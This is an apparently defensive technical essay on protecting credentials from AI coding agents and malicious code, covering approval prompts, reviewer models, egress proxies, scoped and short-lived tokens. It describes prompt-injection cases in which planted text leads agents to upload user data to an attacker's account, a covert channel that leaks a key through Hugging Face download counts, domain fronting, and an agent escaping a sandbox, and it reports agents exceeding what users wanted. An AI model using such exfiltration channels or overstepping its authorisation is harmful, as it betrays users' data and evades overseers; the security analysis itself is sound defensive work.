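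Even a perfect rule about which values a request may contain cannot ensure that the request has a legitimate purpose. An agent restricted to uploading to one branch of one repository could still upload code with a hidden flaw instead of a repair, and an agent restricted to refunding known customers could still issue a refund that nobody is owed. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the documentation for the buffer in Agentic Workflows, notes that some configurations publish content or merge code changes automatically, so a harmful change could go through without anyone reading it.

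### Asking a person first

A person can, at least in principle, take purpose into account. Someone who asked an agent to fix a failing test should notice if it asks to delete a database. But coding agents ask for permission too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

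Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the decline suggests that frequent requests wear down people's attention.

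In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead, and it blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting the feature when it reported this, and its earlier figures are less favourable. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

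An independent company, Trajectory Labs, also tested auto mode against prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest Claude models it tested. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without permission checks, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the reviewer's. Agents built on cheaper models may be at greater risk. In tests that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, 12 low-cost models attempted unauthorised actions in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

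A developer who approves running the test suite sees the command that starts it, but not the requests that a malicious package will send during the run. Auto mode's reviewer is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it would probably miss those requests too. A broker or gateway would receive the requests, but would have to evaluate each one with little information about the task.

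It makes sense to save human approval for a few serious actions. Kenney and colleagues suggest it for money transfers, deletions, publishing outside the company, permission changes, bulk exports, changes to production systems and expensive requests. People seem to think harder about larger, rarer questions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

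A service can also make mistakes reversible, which helps even when every check has failed. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API, so a customer now has two days to notice that an agent has deleted the wrong database. Such a delay inconveniences legitimate users very little. It would not have helped against GitLost, because nobody can reliably take back private files once strangers have read them.

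## Limiting where the code can connect

A gateway that checks repository names or payment amounts is useful only if the code can't send requests another way. Egress control is meant to block other routes by restricting which outside addresses the code can connect to. It also limits what code can do with secrets that nobody remembered to remove or isolate. A malicious package may find the production password in the developer's .env file, but if it can connect only to GitHub and a package registry, it can't log in to the production database or send the password directly to an attacker's server.

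### Settings that code can ignore

Many systems use environment variables to direct traffic to a filtering proxy. Pluto Security examined Anthropic's hosted service for running agents and found the same proxy address in ten variables, and another copy in a format for Java programs. The repetition makes sense because different programs read different variables. The proxy password was a token that listed seven permitted hosts.

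However, a proxy variable only gives a program the proxy's address. A malicious package can ignore it and try to connect directly. That attempt fails if the network drops all traffic not addressed to the proxy. If the machine has ordinary internet access, the variables restrict only programs that use them. To test this, a developer can clear the variables inside the sandbox and try to reach an outside site.

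Tracekit Box's virtual machine has no network card, so code that ignores the proxy settings cannot connect directly to the network. Requests can leave only through a small program inside the machine, which accepts them at a local address and passes them to the proxy over a private channel to the host. A firewall rule can also block direct connections from an ordinary container, as long as the code lacks permission to change the rule.

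### One connection, checked

Suppose the test runner needs a package from pypi.org, the public registry for Python packages, and the developer has approved that site. Ghosh describes these steps:

1. The code gives the proxy the name pypi.org and a port number. It can't look up the numeric address itself, because the virtual machine has no access to the domain name system (DNS).
2. The proxy finds the name on the developer's allowlist. An entry covers one exact name unless the developer adds a wildcard for its subdomains.
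3. The proxy looks up the address on the host. It refuses private networks, the host's own addresses and the cloud metadata service, even for a name on the allowlist.
4. A separate program, the signer, checks the connection against its own policy and records the decision in a signed log.
5. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked, without a second lookup.
6. The code opens an encrypted connection. Its first message normally gives the website's name in readable form, and the proxy forwards the message only if that name is pypi.org.

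If the name is not on the allowlist, the proxy holds the connection for up to two minutes while a person on the host approves or rejects it. The proxy looks up the name only after approval, because the code can put data in the name and the lookup would send it out.

The second step requires an exact comparison, which Claude Code once failed to make. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which retrieves web pages, checked only whether an address began with a trusted site's name. If docs.example were trusted, an attacker who owned attacker.example could pass the check by setting up docs.example.attacker.example.

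The third step is necessary because the owner of a domain can point it at any address, including one inside the developer's own network, where services often trust any machine that can reach them. Connecting to the checked address prevents DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's domain resolves to a harmless address for the check and a private one for the connection.

Lists of refused addresses are easy to get slightly wrong. Two of the nine bugs that fuzzing found in Tracekit Box were gaps in such a list, and both are now fixed. One gap remains on rented cloud machines, where the provider's equipment often translates the public address, so the machine has no record of it. Unless the operator adds this address to the list by hand, code with permission to reach it could connect to services on the host.

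The sixth step deals with shared servers. One company's servers may deliver thousands of websites, so the code could request an approved site and then name a different one when encryption starts. Tracekit Box refuses connections where the names don't match or where the second name is encrypted. But the code can also name the approved site when encryption starts and another site on the same servers in the encrypted request that follows, a technique known as domain fronting. By default, the proxy can read that request only if the site has a registered key. Ghosh writes that Tracekit Box prevents domain fronting, but this seems true only for connections that the proxy decrypts. Many large hosting companies now reject such requests themselves, independently of Tracekit Box.

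Three of Ghosh's 13 end-to-end checks tested these rules, with one case each. The proxy blocked a request to the metadata address, and a package installed normally from PyPI. A request to an unlisted site remained pending approval until the program stopped waiting.

Human approval is probably the weakest part of the design, because people tend to refuse fewer requests as they see more of them. Tracekit Box limits requests to 30 new ones a minute and 16 waiting at once, which is still far more than anyone could consider carefully. The approver also sees only a host and a port, so an unfamiliar documentation site looks much the same as an attacker's server.

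### Approved sites that accept data

According to Ghosh, Tracekit Box controls which hosts the agent may contact but not what the agent sends them. Any allowlist of domains has this limit, and most useful sites accept data in some form. GitHub accepts comments and uploads, which is how the secrets in the Comment and Control attack got past a firewall. The seven hosts in the token that Pluto Security found include GitHub's API and Sentry, which receives error reports.

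Some approved sites also fetch material from other sites on request. One of Tracekit Box's ready-made allowlists allows the public package proxy for the Go programming language. This proxy fetches a package from whatever host the package's name specifies, so code could use it to send project data to an attacker's domain. The only remedy Tracekit Box offers is a smaller allowlist.

Thieves already use approved services in this way. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog, a software security company, found a fake language model built by an AI agent on Hugging Face in November. Its files contained a program that stole credentials and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after publication, the program ran on the machine where it had been made and exposed the agent's API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled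 all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims. A developer who works with language models would probably have to approve Hugging Face, so a list of approved domains would not block the upload.

### A key in forty downloads

Blocking uploads and comments does not close every channel, because a site can pass information to an attacker merely by counting visits.

Until June 2026, Claude Code had such a channel to Hugging Face. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the WebFetch tool pre-approved every path on huggingface.co, so it could fetch a file from anyone's repository without asking the user, even if a developer had restricted which tools were permitted. Hugging Face counts such fetches as downloads. An attacker who got Claude Code to read planted text could direct it to fetch particular files from the attacker's own repositories, encoding a message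 in the download counts.

Suppose a key has 40 characters, each chosen at random from 64 symbols, and an attacker sets up 64 repositories, one for each symbol. To send a character, the hijacked agent downloads a file from the matching repository, and the attacker sees which repository's download count goes up. Each download reveals one character, or 6 bits, so 40 downloads reveal the entire 240-bit key.

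More generally, a request that selects one of N counters conveys log₂ N bits, so leaking the 240-bit key takes 240 / log₂ N requests. If the attacker can read only the final totals, not the order of the downloads, they need a separate set of counters for each position in the key.

| What one request conveys | Bits per request | Requests for the key | Counters, if only totals are visible |
|---|---|---|---|
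| The whole key, in a comment or upload | 240 | 1 | None |
| Two characters | 12 | 20 | 81,920 |
| One character | 6 | 40 | 2,560 |
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 240 | 480 |

In practice, a lost request or an automatic retry could garble a character, and other people's downloads would add noise. But strangers have little reason to download from an obscure repository, and the attacker could have the agent send the key twice, which takes only 80 requests.

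Rate limits therefore offer little protection. At one request a minute, the key leaks in 40 minutes, and at one an hour, it leaks in less than two days. A limit low enough to prevent this would also prevent ordinary work. In Ghosh's demonstration of Tracekit Box, the seven commands an operator ran to install two pieces of software and test a few routes out of the virtual machine took 39 connections.

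Rate limits protect large collections of data much better than they protect passwords. A one-megabyte customer table holds 8 million bits, so sending it at 6 bits per request would take about 1.3 million requests, or more than 15 days at one request a second. A company worried mainly about losing its customer table therefore has good reason to limit requests, but the same limit does little to protect the database password.

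Alarms based on volume have the same weakness. The key's 240 bits are 30 bytes, less than many web addresses, so an alarm that counted requests would need to be very sensitive, and sensitive alarms go off constantly. In Ghosh's demonstration, the signer's standard rules flagged all 39 connections, including routine package downloads. Since a flag doesn't block a connection, a reviewer would have had 39 warnings to read and no obvious reason to single any out.

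Looking for an odd pattern would be more promising. For example, someone reading the transcript of a coding session might notice an agent fetching the same small file from dozens of unknown repositories. An attacker who controls a package is harder to detect, because code in a subprocess can space out its requests over hours without the model's involvement.

OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists versions of Claude Code from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 as affected and scores the flaw 6.0 out of 10, a medium severity. The score reflects both the potential for a serious loss of confidential data and the conditions an attack requires, including some activity by the user. That seems reasonable for this flaw, but the technique is more serious because any approved site with public counters can be used in the same way.

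WebFetch is also part of the agent program, not a shell command, and it had its own list of approved sites. A developer who put strict network rules on shell commands could therefore still have been exposed. Network rules around the whole agent program, such as those of a virtual machine, cover both shell commands and WebFetch.

### An attacker's key at an approved provider

Code can also send data out through an approved service by signing in as someone else. The model provider is the most difficult case, because an agent program inside a sandbox can't run without access to it.

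In October 2025, *Claude Pirate*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, described such an attack on Claude's Code Interpreter, which runs code for users of Anthropic's chatbot. The default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed connections to api.anthropic.com. Anthropic's API includes a file service, which stores files in the account whose key is sent with the request.

In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to analyse a document that contained planted instructions. Claude saved the user's most recent conversation to a file in the sandbox, then ran code that uploaded the file to the attacker's account, using the attacker's API key from the document. One upload could hold 30 megabytes, a million times the size of the 240-bit key.

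Claude often refused, apparently because an API key in plain view looked suspicious, but the researcher eventually found a version that it followed. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as outside the scope of its disclosure programme. Five days later it said this had been a mistake and such flaws were in scope.

The same route worked against Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on files on a user's computer. PromptArmor, another security company, connected it to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, then gave it a file with a hidden instruction. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only a few domains, but Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Anthropic's API was one of them and that the attacker supplied the API key.

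Key isolation in the usual sense does not address this attack, because the attacker wants the code to use a key it can read. A stricter list of domains would not have helped either, as long as the agent needed to reach the provider. InfoQ (2026) concludes that approving a domain gives the code access to every function reachable through it.

### What the remedies cost

Anthropic responded by binding the service to one account. According to InfoQ, Cowork's virtual machine now has a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to that machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks certain headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch external content. Embrace The Red had proposed nearly the same restriction, limiting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account.

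Some credential proxies should provide this protection as a side effect. Docker's proxy and NVIDIA's router overwrite any key the code supplies when it calls the model, so either would replace an attacker's key with the developer's, as long as the service doesn't accept keys anywhere else. Ghosh doesn't say that Tracekit Box overwrites keys, so an attacker's key would presumably get through.

Binding requires the proxy to be programmed with how each service identifies accounts, and it blocks legitimate use of a second account. It also works only if the account is private. A file uploaded to the developer's own storage is of little use to an attacker if it stays there, but anyone can read a comment on a public GitHub project, whichever account posted it. For GitHub, the developer also needs to limit what the account can publish.

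Inspecting the content of requests is more general. Tracekit Box has a setting that decrypts traffic to every approved site and searches it for registered secrets. With this setting on, programs that accept only a service's own certificate stop working, and a person can no longer approve unlisted sites. The search should catch accidental leaks, such as a log containing a registered key being attached to a bug report. It won't catch a key that code encrypts before sending, or a leak through the download channel, where no request contains any part of the key.

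Decryption is more useful if the proxy also restricts paths. A rule that allowed only the developer's own repositories on Hugging Face would have prevented the attacker from using a private set of counters. Someone has to extend the rule whenever the project needs a new model. An attacker might also still try to read a message from the public download count of an approved repository, though other people's downloads would make that much harder.

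A company can set up a read-only mirror by copying the packages it needs to its own server. The code can download from that server but can't upload to it or reach the original registry. The mirror should hold a fixed collection, because if it fetches missing packages on demand, the code can again leak data through its choice of packages. Someone then has to keep the collection up to date with new packages and security fixes. Hostile code can also attack the mirror's software. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes an agent that escaped OpenAI's sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the server that cached packages.

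Cutting off the network altogether is the strongest measure, and it hinders some tasks very little. The agent program still has to reach its model, so it must run outside the disconnected sandbox. InfoQ reports that Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent program onto the user's computer to make it more reliable, while the code it runs stayed in the virtual machine. With that arrangement, a developer could block the code from connecting even to the model provider's address.

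The developer with the failing test could first install the project's packages in a sandbox with network access but no secrets. The test suite could then run without a network, against a disposable database in the same sandbox. A malicious package could steal at most the source code during installation, and it couldn't send anything out during the tests. This doesn't work for tests that call outside services, and an agent that needs another package halfway through has to stop and get it.

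A test runner with no network access can still leak a password through its output, which the agent program reads. If the output also contains planted instructions, the model may pass the password to a tool with internet access. The developer therefore has to limit WebFetch and similar tools separately, or switch them off while the agent handles output from unreviewed code.

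## Short-lived, scoped and sender-constrained credentials

If code can leak a key through forty downloads, it makes sense to limit what a thief can do with a leaked key. An issuer can give a credential an expiry time, restrict what it permits, or tie it to a second secret that the thief is unlikely to have. The service that accepts the credential enforces these limits, so they still apply after hostile code has got past the environment filter, the proxy and the network rules.

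### How a job gets a temporary token

Suppose the developer with the failing test moves the agent into GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and the tests need sample data from AWS, Amazon's cloud. The traditional approach is to create a permanent AWS key and save a copy in GitHub. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes an alternative that needs no stored key:

1. An administrator creates a role in AWS, which is a set of permissions, and writes a rule about which GitHub jobs may use it.
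2. When the job runs, it requests an identity token. GitHub returns a signed statement whose fields, called claims, include the repository, the branch and the event that started the job.
3. The job sends this statement to AWS.
4. AWS verifies GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the rule.
5. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials with the role's permissions and an expiry time.

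This arrangement is called workload identity federation, and model providers now offer it too. In Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the administrator registers GitHub as a trusted issuer, creates a service account, and writes a rule that connects the two. A job whose claims match the rule can then call Claude without a stored API key. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes the same pattern for its API and, in beta, for Codex.

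For access to GitHub itself, the job doesn't need an exchange, because GitHub creates a token called GITHUB_TOKEN at the start of every job. Programs outside GitHub Actions can use a GitHub App, a registered integration that gets its own tokens. The current lifetimes differ a good deal:

| Credential | Lifetime | Limits on its scope |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's identity token | 5 minutes in GitHub's example | Proves identity but gives no access by itself |
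| GITHUB_TOKEN | Until the job ends, and at most 6 hours on GitHub's machines or 24 hours on the user's own | One repository |
| GitHub App token | 1 hour | Chosen repositories and permissions |
| AWS session | 15 minutes to 12 hours, 1 hour by default | The role's permissions, and optionally fewer |
| Anthropic access token | 1 minute to 24 hours, 1 hour by default | By default, the same access as an API key for one workspace |

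Anthropic also caps its token's lifetime at twice the remaining life of the identity token. With a five-minute identity token like the one in GitHub's example, a job could get a Claude token that lasts at most ten minutes, even if the rule allows an hour.

AWS credentials can outlast the GitHub job they were issued for, although GitHub writes that the cloud provider's token is valid only for the job and then expires. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, a session lasts for a fixed time, an hour unless the caller requests otherwise, and AWS receives no signal in the exchange when the job finishes. With the default, a five-minute job can leave behind credentials that work for another 55 minutes.

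### Thirty minutes or forty-five days

A credential stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days, or 2,160 times as long, for a key that the owner replaces every 90 days.

The average overstates the protection against a fast thief. If a token lasts for time L and the thief needs a shorter time t to use it, the theft succeeds with probability 1 − t/L. An automated theft that takes one minute therefore succeeds against a one-hour token about 59 times in 60.

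| Time the thief needs | 15-minute token | 1-hour token | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 minutes | 33% | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 day | 0% | 0% | 99% |

A real thief can do better than this. A malicious package that runs just after the job fetches its token gets nearly the full hour. Anthropic's client software also tries to replace a token two minutes before it expires. If the replacement works, a program that makes regular requests never holds a token with less than about two minutes left, so a one-minute theft would succeed every time.

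Short lifetimes help much more against slow leaks. Many of the Claude Code approval files that Apiiro found had been public for months, so a one-hour token in one of them would have expired long before most people could have found it. The same applies to tokens in old logs, screenshots and saved conversations. Nearly half of the secrets stolen in the Nx attack still worked when GitGuardian checked them. That share would probably have been much smaller if most of the secrets had expired within hours.

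Expiry doesn't prevent damage that takes seconds, such as the deletion of the PocketOS database, or undo what someone did with the token. A thief with an hour of write access can upload a change with a hidden flaw, and the change remains after the token expires. A thief can also use a temporary credential to create a permanent one. AWS blocks temporary role sessions from two operations that issue more temporary credentials, but otherwise lets them call any service that the role's permissions allow. If those permissions include creating access keys, the thief can create one with no expiry date.

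### The right to renew

Long tasks often outlast their tokens, so something has to fetch new ones. If the code in the sandbox can do this, a short token lifetime gives little protection, because a thief can keep getting new tokens until the right to renew ends.

According to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*, a job that is allowed to request identity tokens has two environment variables, one with the address to call and one with a token to send there. A malicious package that finds them can request a new identity token at any time during the job and exchange it for a new AWS session. The session lasts one hour by default, but the caller can request a longer one, up to the role's maximum, which an administrator can set anywhere from one hour to 12. If the job runs for the full six hours and the maximum is 12, hostile code could request a last session shortly before the job ends and have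 access until almost 18 hours after it started.

The package doesn't have to do the exchange itself, because an identity token is also a bearer token and someone else can exchange it. In the attack on Claude Code's GitHub Action, the planted instruction had the agent send out the credentials for this kind of exchange. SPIRL's *Tutorial*, from a vendor of identity software, notes that Anthropic can refuse an identity token that has already been used, which makes a leaked token useless once the job has exchanged it. This doesn't help if the attacker uses the token first, or if the code can request another.

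A GitHub App gets its one-hour tokens by signing requests with a private key, and anyone who copies that key can create new tokens until the owner replaces it. GitHub tells users of its official token-creating action to store the key among the repository's secrets. *GitHub App*, from the documentation of fnox, a tool that manages secrets on a developer's computer, shows the same arrangement on a laptop, where the key can sit in an ordinary file. If a developer replaced a permanent GitHub token with this setup, the test runner could read the file and get a new token every hour. That could be worse than keeping the permanent token, because the app may have access to many more repositories.

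OpenAI's exchange returns no refresh token, so renewal requires another valid identity token or certificate. This is better than giving the code a long-lived refresh token, like the one that the badly written skill for Google's office software printed. But a job that can still get identity tokens can keep renewing.

The remedy is to do the exchange outside the sandbox and give the code only the resulting token or a placeholder for it. Claude Code's environment scrub partly does this because, according to Anthropic, it also removes the credentials for requesting GitHub's identity tokens. The scrub leaves GITHUB_TOKEN in place, so the test runner can use it until the job ends, but it can't obtain new credentials through its own environment.

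Splitting the work between two jobs is more robust. GitHub lets developers give a single job permission to request identity tokens. The tests could run in a job without this permission, and a separate job that runs no unreviewed code could handle anything that needs AWS. If the tests need data from AWS, the AWS job could run first and pass the data to them.

Someone who holds an AWS session can sometimes also renew their access by using the session to take on another role, which AWS calls role chaining. AWS limits each chained session to an hour but doesn't limit the length of the chain. If two roles trust each other, someone who holds a session for one could switch between them indefinitely. An administrator can prevent this by not letting the agent's role take on others.

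### Fewer actions, fewer resources, one recipient

Issuers can usually limit both what a token allows and what it applies to. A program requesting a GitHub App token can list up to 500 repositories and the permissions it wants for them. If it lists nothing, according to GitHub, the token covers everything the app can reach. In AWS, a session policy limits a session to the permissions that both the policy and the role allow. If the role allows reading and writing in ten storage folders and the policy allows reading in one, the session can only read in that one. If the policy also allows deletion but the role doesn't, the session can't delete anything. Similarly, OpenAI's rules can narrow a service account's permissions but can't extend them.

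These limits prevent any request from gaining more than the administrator granted, but the caller often decides whether to narrow the permissions further. Hostile code that performs the exchange itself would leave out the session policy and receive the role's full permissions. A trusted program therefore has to request the narrow token, or the administrator has to narrow the role itself.

A token can also name its intended recipient, called its audience. Suppose an agent connects to two outside services through MCP, a protocol that many agents use to reach tools. If both services accept any token from the same login provider, a dishonest operator of the first can take the agent's token and use it at the second. If the token names its audience, the second service can check it and reject a token issued for the first. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote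 MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MCP specification has required this check since June 2025. The check only protects against use at other services, so it doesn't stop a malicious package that sends the token to its intended recipient.

OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) is a standard way to obtain such a token from a broader one. A program sends its existing token to the authorisation server, the part of the login system that issues tokens, and names the service and permissions it needs. The server checks its policy and returns a new token. The program can also send a second token that identifies the agent, and the server can record in the new token that the agent is acting for the user. A service that reads this record can treat the agent differently from the user, for example by blocking it from deleting anything.

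In the running example, the agent program could hold a token for the company's internal systems and exchange it for one that only reads the build logs. The test runner would get the second token, and a malicious package could do no more with it than read build logs. The standard doesn't guarantee this outcome, because the server's policy determines whether the new token is really narrower. The first token also has to stay out of the sandbox, or the package will exchange it for something better. (Anthropic's federation uses a related standard, RFC 7523, in which a signed statement takes the place of a password.)

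Even a narrow scope limits only the types of actions an agent can take. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of "email.send", an ordinary OAuth scope that doesn't restrict the recipient, the content or the task. A token with this scope would let an agent email an invoice to a customer, but it would also let a hijacked agent email the whole inbox to a stranger. To prevent such misuse, a broker or gateway has to apply rules about the values in each request.

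### Macaroons

With token exchange, a program has to contact the issuer each time it needs a narrower token. Macaroons, a token format that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let any holder add restrictions without contacting anyone.

The format relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Someone without the key can't calculate the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. The issuer has a secret key K and gives the token an identifier. It then calculates a signature:

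s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

The holder receives the identifier and s₀, but not K. To add a restriction c₁, such as "only the repository shop", the holder uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The holder passes on the identifier, the restriction and s₁, and keeps s₀. The next holder can add c₂, such as "expires at 14:30", in the same way. Nobody who has only s₂ can remove either restriction, because that would require an earlier signature. When the service receives the token, it repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with the token's signature. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

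A macaroon suits an agent that hands out small tasks, because the agent can narrow the token for each one. But the service has to support the format and interpret its restrictions, and the developer can't turn an ordinary GitHub token or database password into a macaroon. The agent program also has to keep the broader version away from the code, because a test runner that can find s₀ in a file can use it instead of the narrower s₂.

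Researchers have begun to adapt the idea to agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called CAPMAS that selects permissions based on the meaning of the task and issues them as macaroons. *AGENTCAP* (2026) instead uses ordinary signed tokens, each for one action on one resource, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. An agent can pass a token on to another agent, but the new token must cover the same action and resource, can't expire later or allow more calls, and must allow fewer handovers, which limits the length of the chain.

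These rules limit each new token but not the total. An agent with ten calls left could give ten to each of five helpers, for 50 in all, unless the gateway also counts their calls against the original token. A macaroon with a restriction like "at most ten calls" has the same problem, because the service has to keep the count.

### Tokens tied to a private key

A sender-constrained token is useless to someone who has copied only the token. OAuth has two standard ways of achieving this. The first, called DPoP (RFC 9449), works with signatures:

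1. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It requests a token and signs the request with the private key. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. For each later request, the program signs a short proof that contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature, compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token, and makes sure that the proof belongs to this request.

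The second way (RFC 8705) uses mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which the program presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. In ordinary HTTPS, only the service does this. The issuer puts the fingerprint of the program's certificate into the token, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate.

OpenAI offers something close to this for its API. A program can present a client certificate to obtain a temporary token, and must then send both the token and "an accepted client certificate" with its requests. An outsider with only the token therefore could not use it. The wording doesn't make clear, though, whether the program has to send the same certificate it used to obtain the token. If it doesn't, a thief who already had another accepted certificate from the same organisation could use the token.

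Both methods fail if the private key is in the sandbox. A malicious package that can read the token from a file can usually read the key from the file next to it, and an attacker can then sign proofs from any machine. Tying the token to the key then mainly protects against leaks that expose only the token, such as a log of request headers.

The developer can instead put the key where the code can't read it, in a separate process or a security chip. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes such a module, which holds the private keys and returns only signed or encrypted results. According to the paper, credentials then can't leak through the model's context, because no private key enters it. This is true of the key, but if the test runner can get a signature from the module, a malicious package can too, and the service will accept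 the resulting request. The module becomes another confused deputy, like the SSH agent that Docker makes available in its sandboxes.

Code that can get signatures may even be able to request DPoP proofs with future timestamps and send them to an attacker along with the token. The attacker could then use them from another machine without having the key. RFC 9449 lets a service prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent value that the service supplied. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly concludes that these tokens make replay harder but don't prove that the model chose an action for an authorised purpose.

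Sender-constrained tokens are most useful in combination with a credential proxy. If the proxy holds both the token and the private key, and signs only requests that satisfy its rules, a token that leaks by another route is useless without the private key. This would prevent harm when a service repeats the token in a response and the proxy's filter misses it. It would also help if an attacker read the token in a log at the destination.

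*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that gives each agent its own certificate when it starts. By default, the platform stops an agent after five idle minutes and deletes its identity. Every connection to an internal service uses mutual TLS, so the platform can identify the calling agent and refuse anything its policy doesn't allow. Other secrets go only to the container that needs them, never to the one that runs the agent.

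Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. They support this by comparing features rather than testing an attack, and they list some access controls as unfinished. A helper next to the agent handles the secure connections, so hostile code in the agent's container could presumably send requests through it under the agent's identity. The certificate wouldn't stop those requests, though the policy would limit what they could reach.

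### What changes for the three secrets

In a GitHub job, federation can replace the model API key with a token that expires, and Anthropic's records show which service account used it. With the default scope, though, the token gives the same access to the workspace as an API key, so a thief could still run up a large bill within the hour. A separate workspace with a low rate limit would reduce this risk, because Anthropic applies the workspace's limits to the token.

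Federation is harder on a laptop because there is usually no platform that can sign a statement about the job. A company could run its own service that gives each developer a temporary token after login. Claude Code can get its key from a helper program, and a variable sets how often it does so. The test runner must not be able to run the same helper, because it could then get new keys itself.

For the GitHub token, scope matters more than lifetime. The agent only needs to read one repository while it works on the test, so it could have a read-only token for that repository, and a separate process could upload the finished change after the developer has looked at it. The malicious package could then copy the source code but couldn't upload or delete anything. Even the standard GITHUB_TOKEN would have prevented the theft in the GitLost demonstration, because GitHub limits it to the repository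 that contains the workflow, and the attack relied on access to other, private repositories. Neither the GITHUB_TOKEN nor a GitHub App token is tied to a private key, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

The production password should not be on the machine at all. If another task needed production data, the developer could replace the permanent password with a temporary database account. HashiCorp Vault, a secrets manager that can accept GitHub's identity tokens, can create such an account on request and delete it afterwards. The account should have read-only access to just the tables the task needs. A test suite that deletes its data when it finishes would then get an error. If the account had full rights, the test suite could delete the customer table even if the password was valid for only ten minutes.

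### Static keys are still common

Several measurements suggest that long-lived keys remain normal, though no published count covers all agents. In the largest, Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for remote MCP servers, programs that connect agents to outside services, and confirmed 7,973 by sending each one the protocol's opening message.

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
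|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Of the servers that required authentication, 49% relied on a static credential. Most of the servers without authentication that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one that wasn't gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records.

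*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. The two studies chose their servers differently, so the gap doesn't indicate a trend. Most of the 414 had either no authentication or a static bearer token. In the cases that the researchers reported as vulnerabilities, the token was often predictable or empty, so expiry and scope limits would not have kept an attacker out.

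OAuth alone doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one security flaw in each, including many that could let an attacker take over an account. They could test only servers that let new programs register automatically, so the 119 were not a random sample. Flaws in that registration process affected 96.6% of them.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey of companies, lists static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts as the most common ways in which agents log in. Strata, which commissioned the survey, gives the figures as 44%, 43% and 35%. These add up to more than 100%, so many organisations must use more than one method, and they don't show what share of agents uses each. Strata sells identity software that replaces static keys, so it has an interest in finding many of them,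 but the results fit what the other studies found on the internet.

None of these figures measures how much access the keys grant, which may matter more than their age. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on how coding agents should get limited, revocable credentials.

### Why developers keep them

Some services offer only long-lived API keys. FRED, the economic data service in Corvic's experiments, requires an ordinary API key, and the developer can't make that key expire after an hour. Even if the key is kept behind a proxy, it can leak from the proxy or the service, and it then works until someone replaces it.

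Other services' scopes are too coarse. The request that creates a GitHub App token can limit it to one repository but not to one branch. Anthropic's default scope covers everything a workspace's API key does. When the narrowest available scope is still too broad, the developer has to give the agent a separate account, project or workspace, which takes more work but creates a firm boundary.

Agents also make it harder to choose a token's scope in advance. A conventional program does the same things every day, so its author can list the permissions it needs. An agent fixing a test may discover that the fault is in another repository. If its token covers only the first repository, it has to stop and ask for more access. Developers who get tired of these requests will probably issue a broad token at the start, much as they approve nearly every permission request.

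CAPMAS and similar systems try to avoid the problem by working out the permissions from the task description. This could save a lot of work, but security then depends partly on how the system interprets language. The system would have to rely only on the user's own request, because if it also considered text the agent had read since, an attacker could plant a bug report to get the agent access to the production database.

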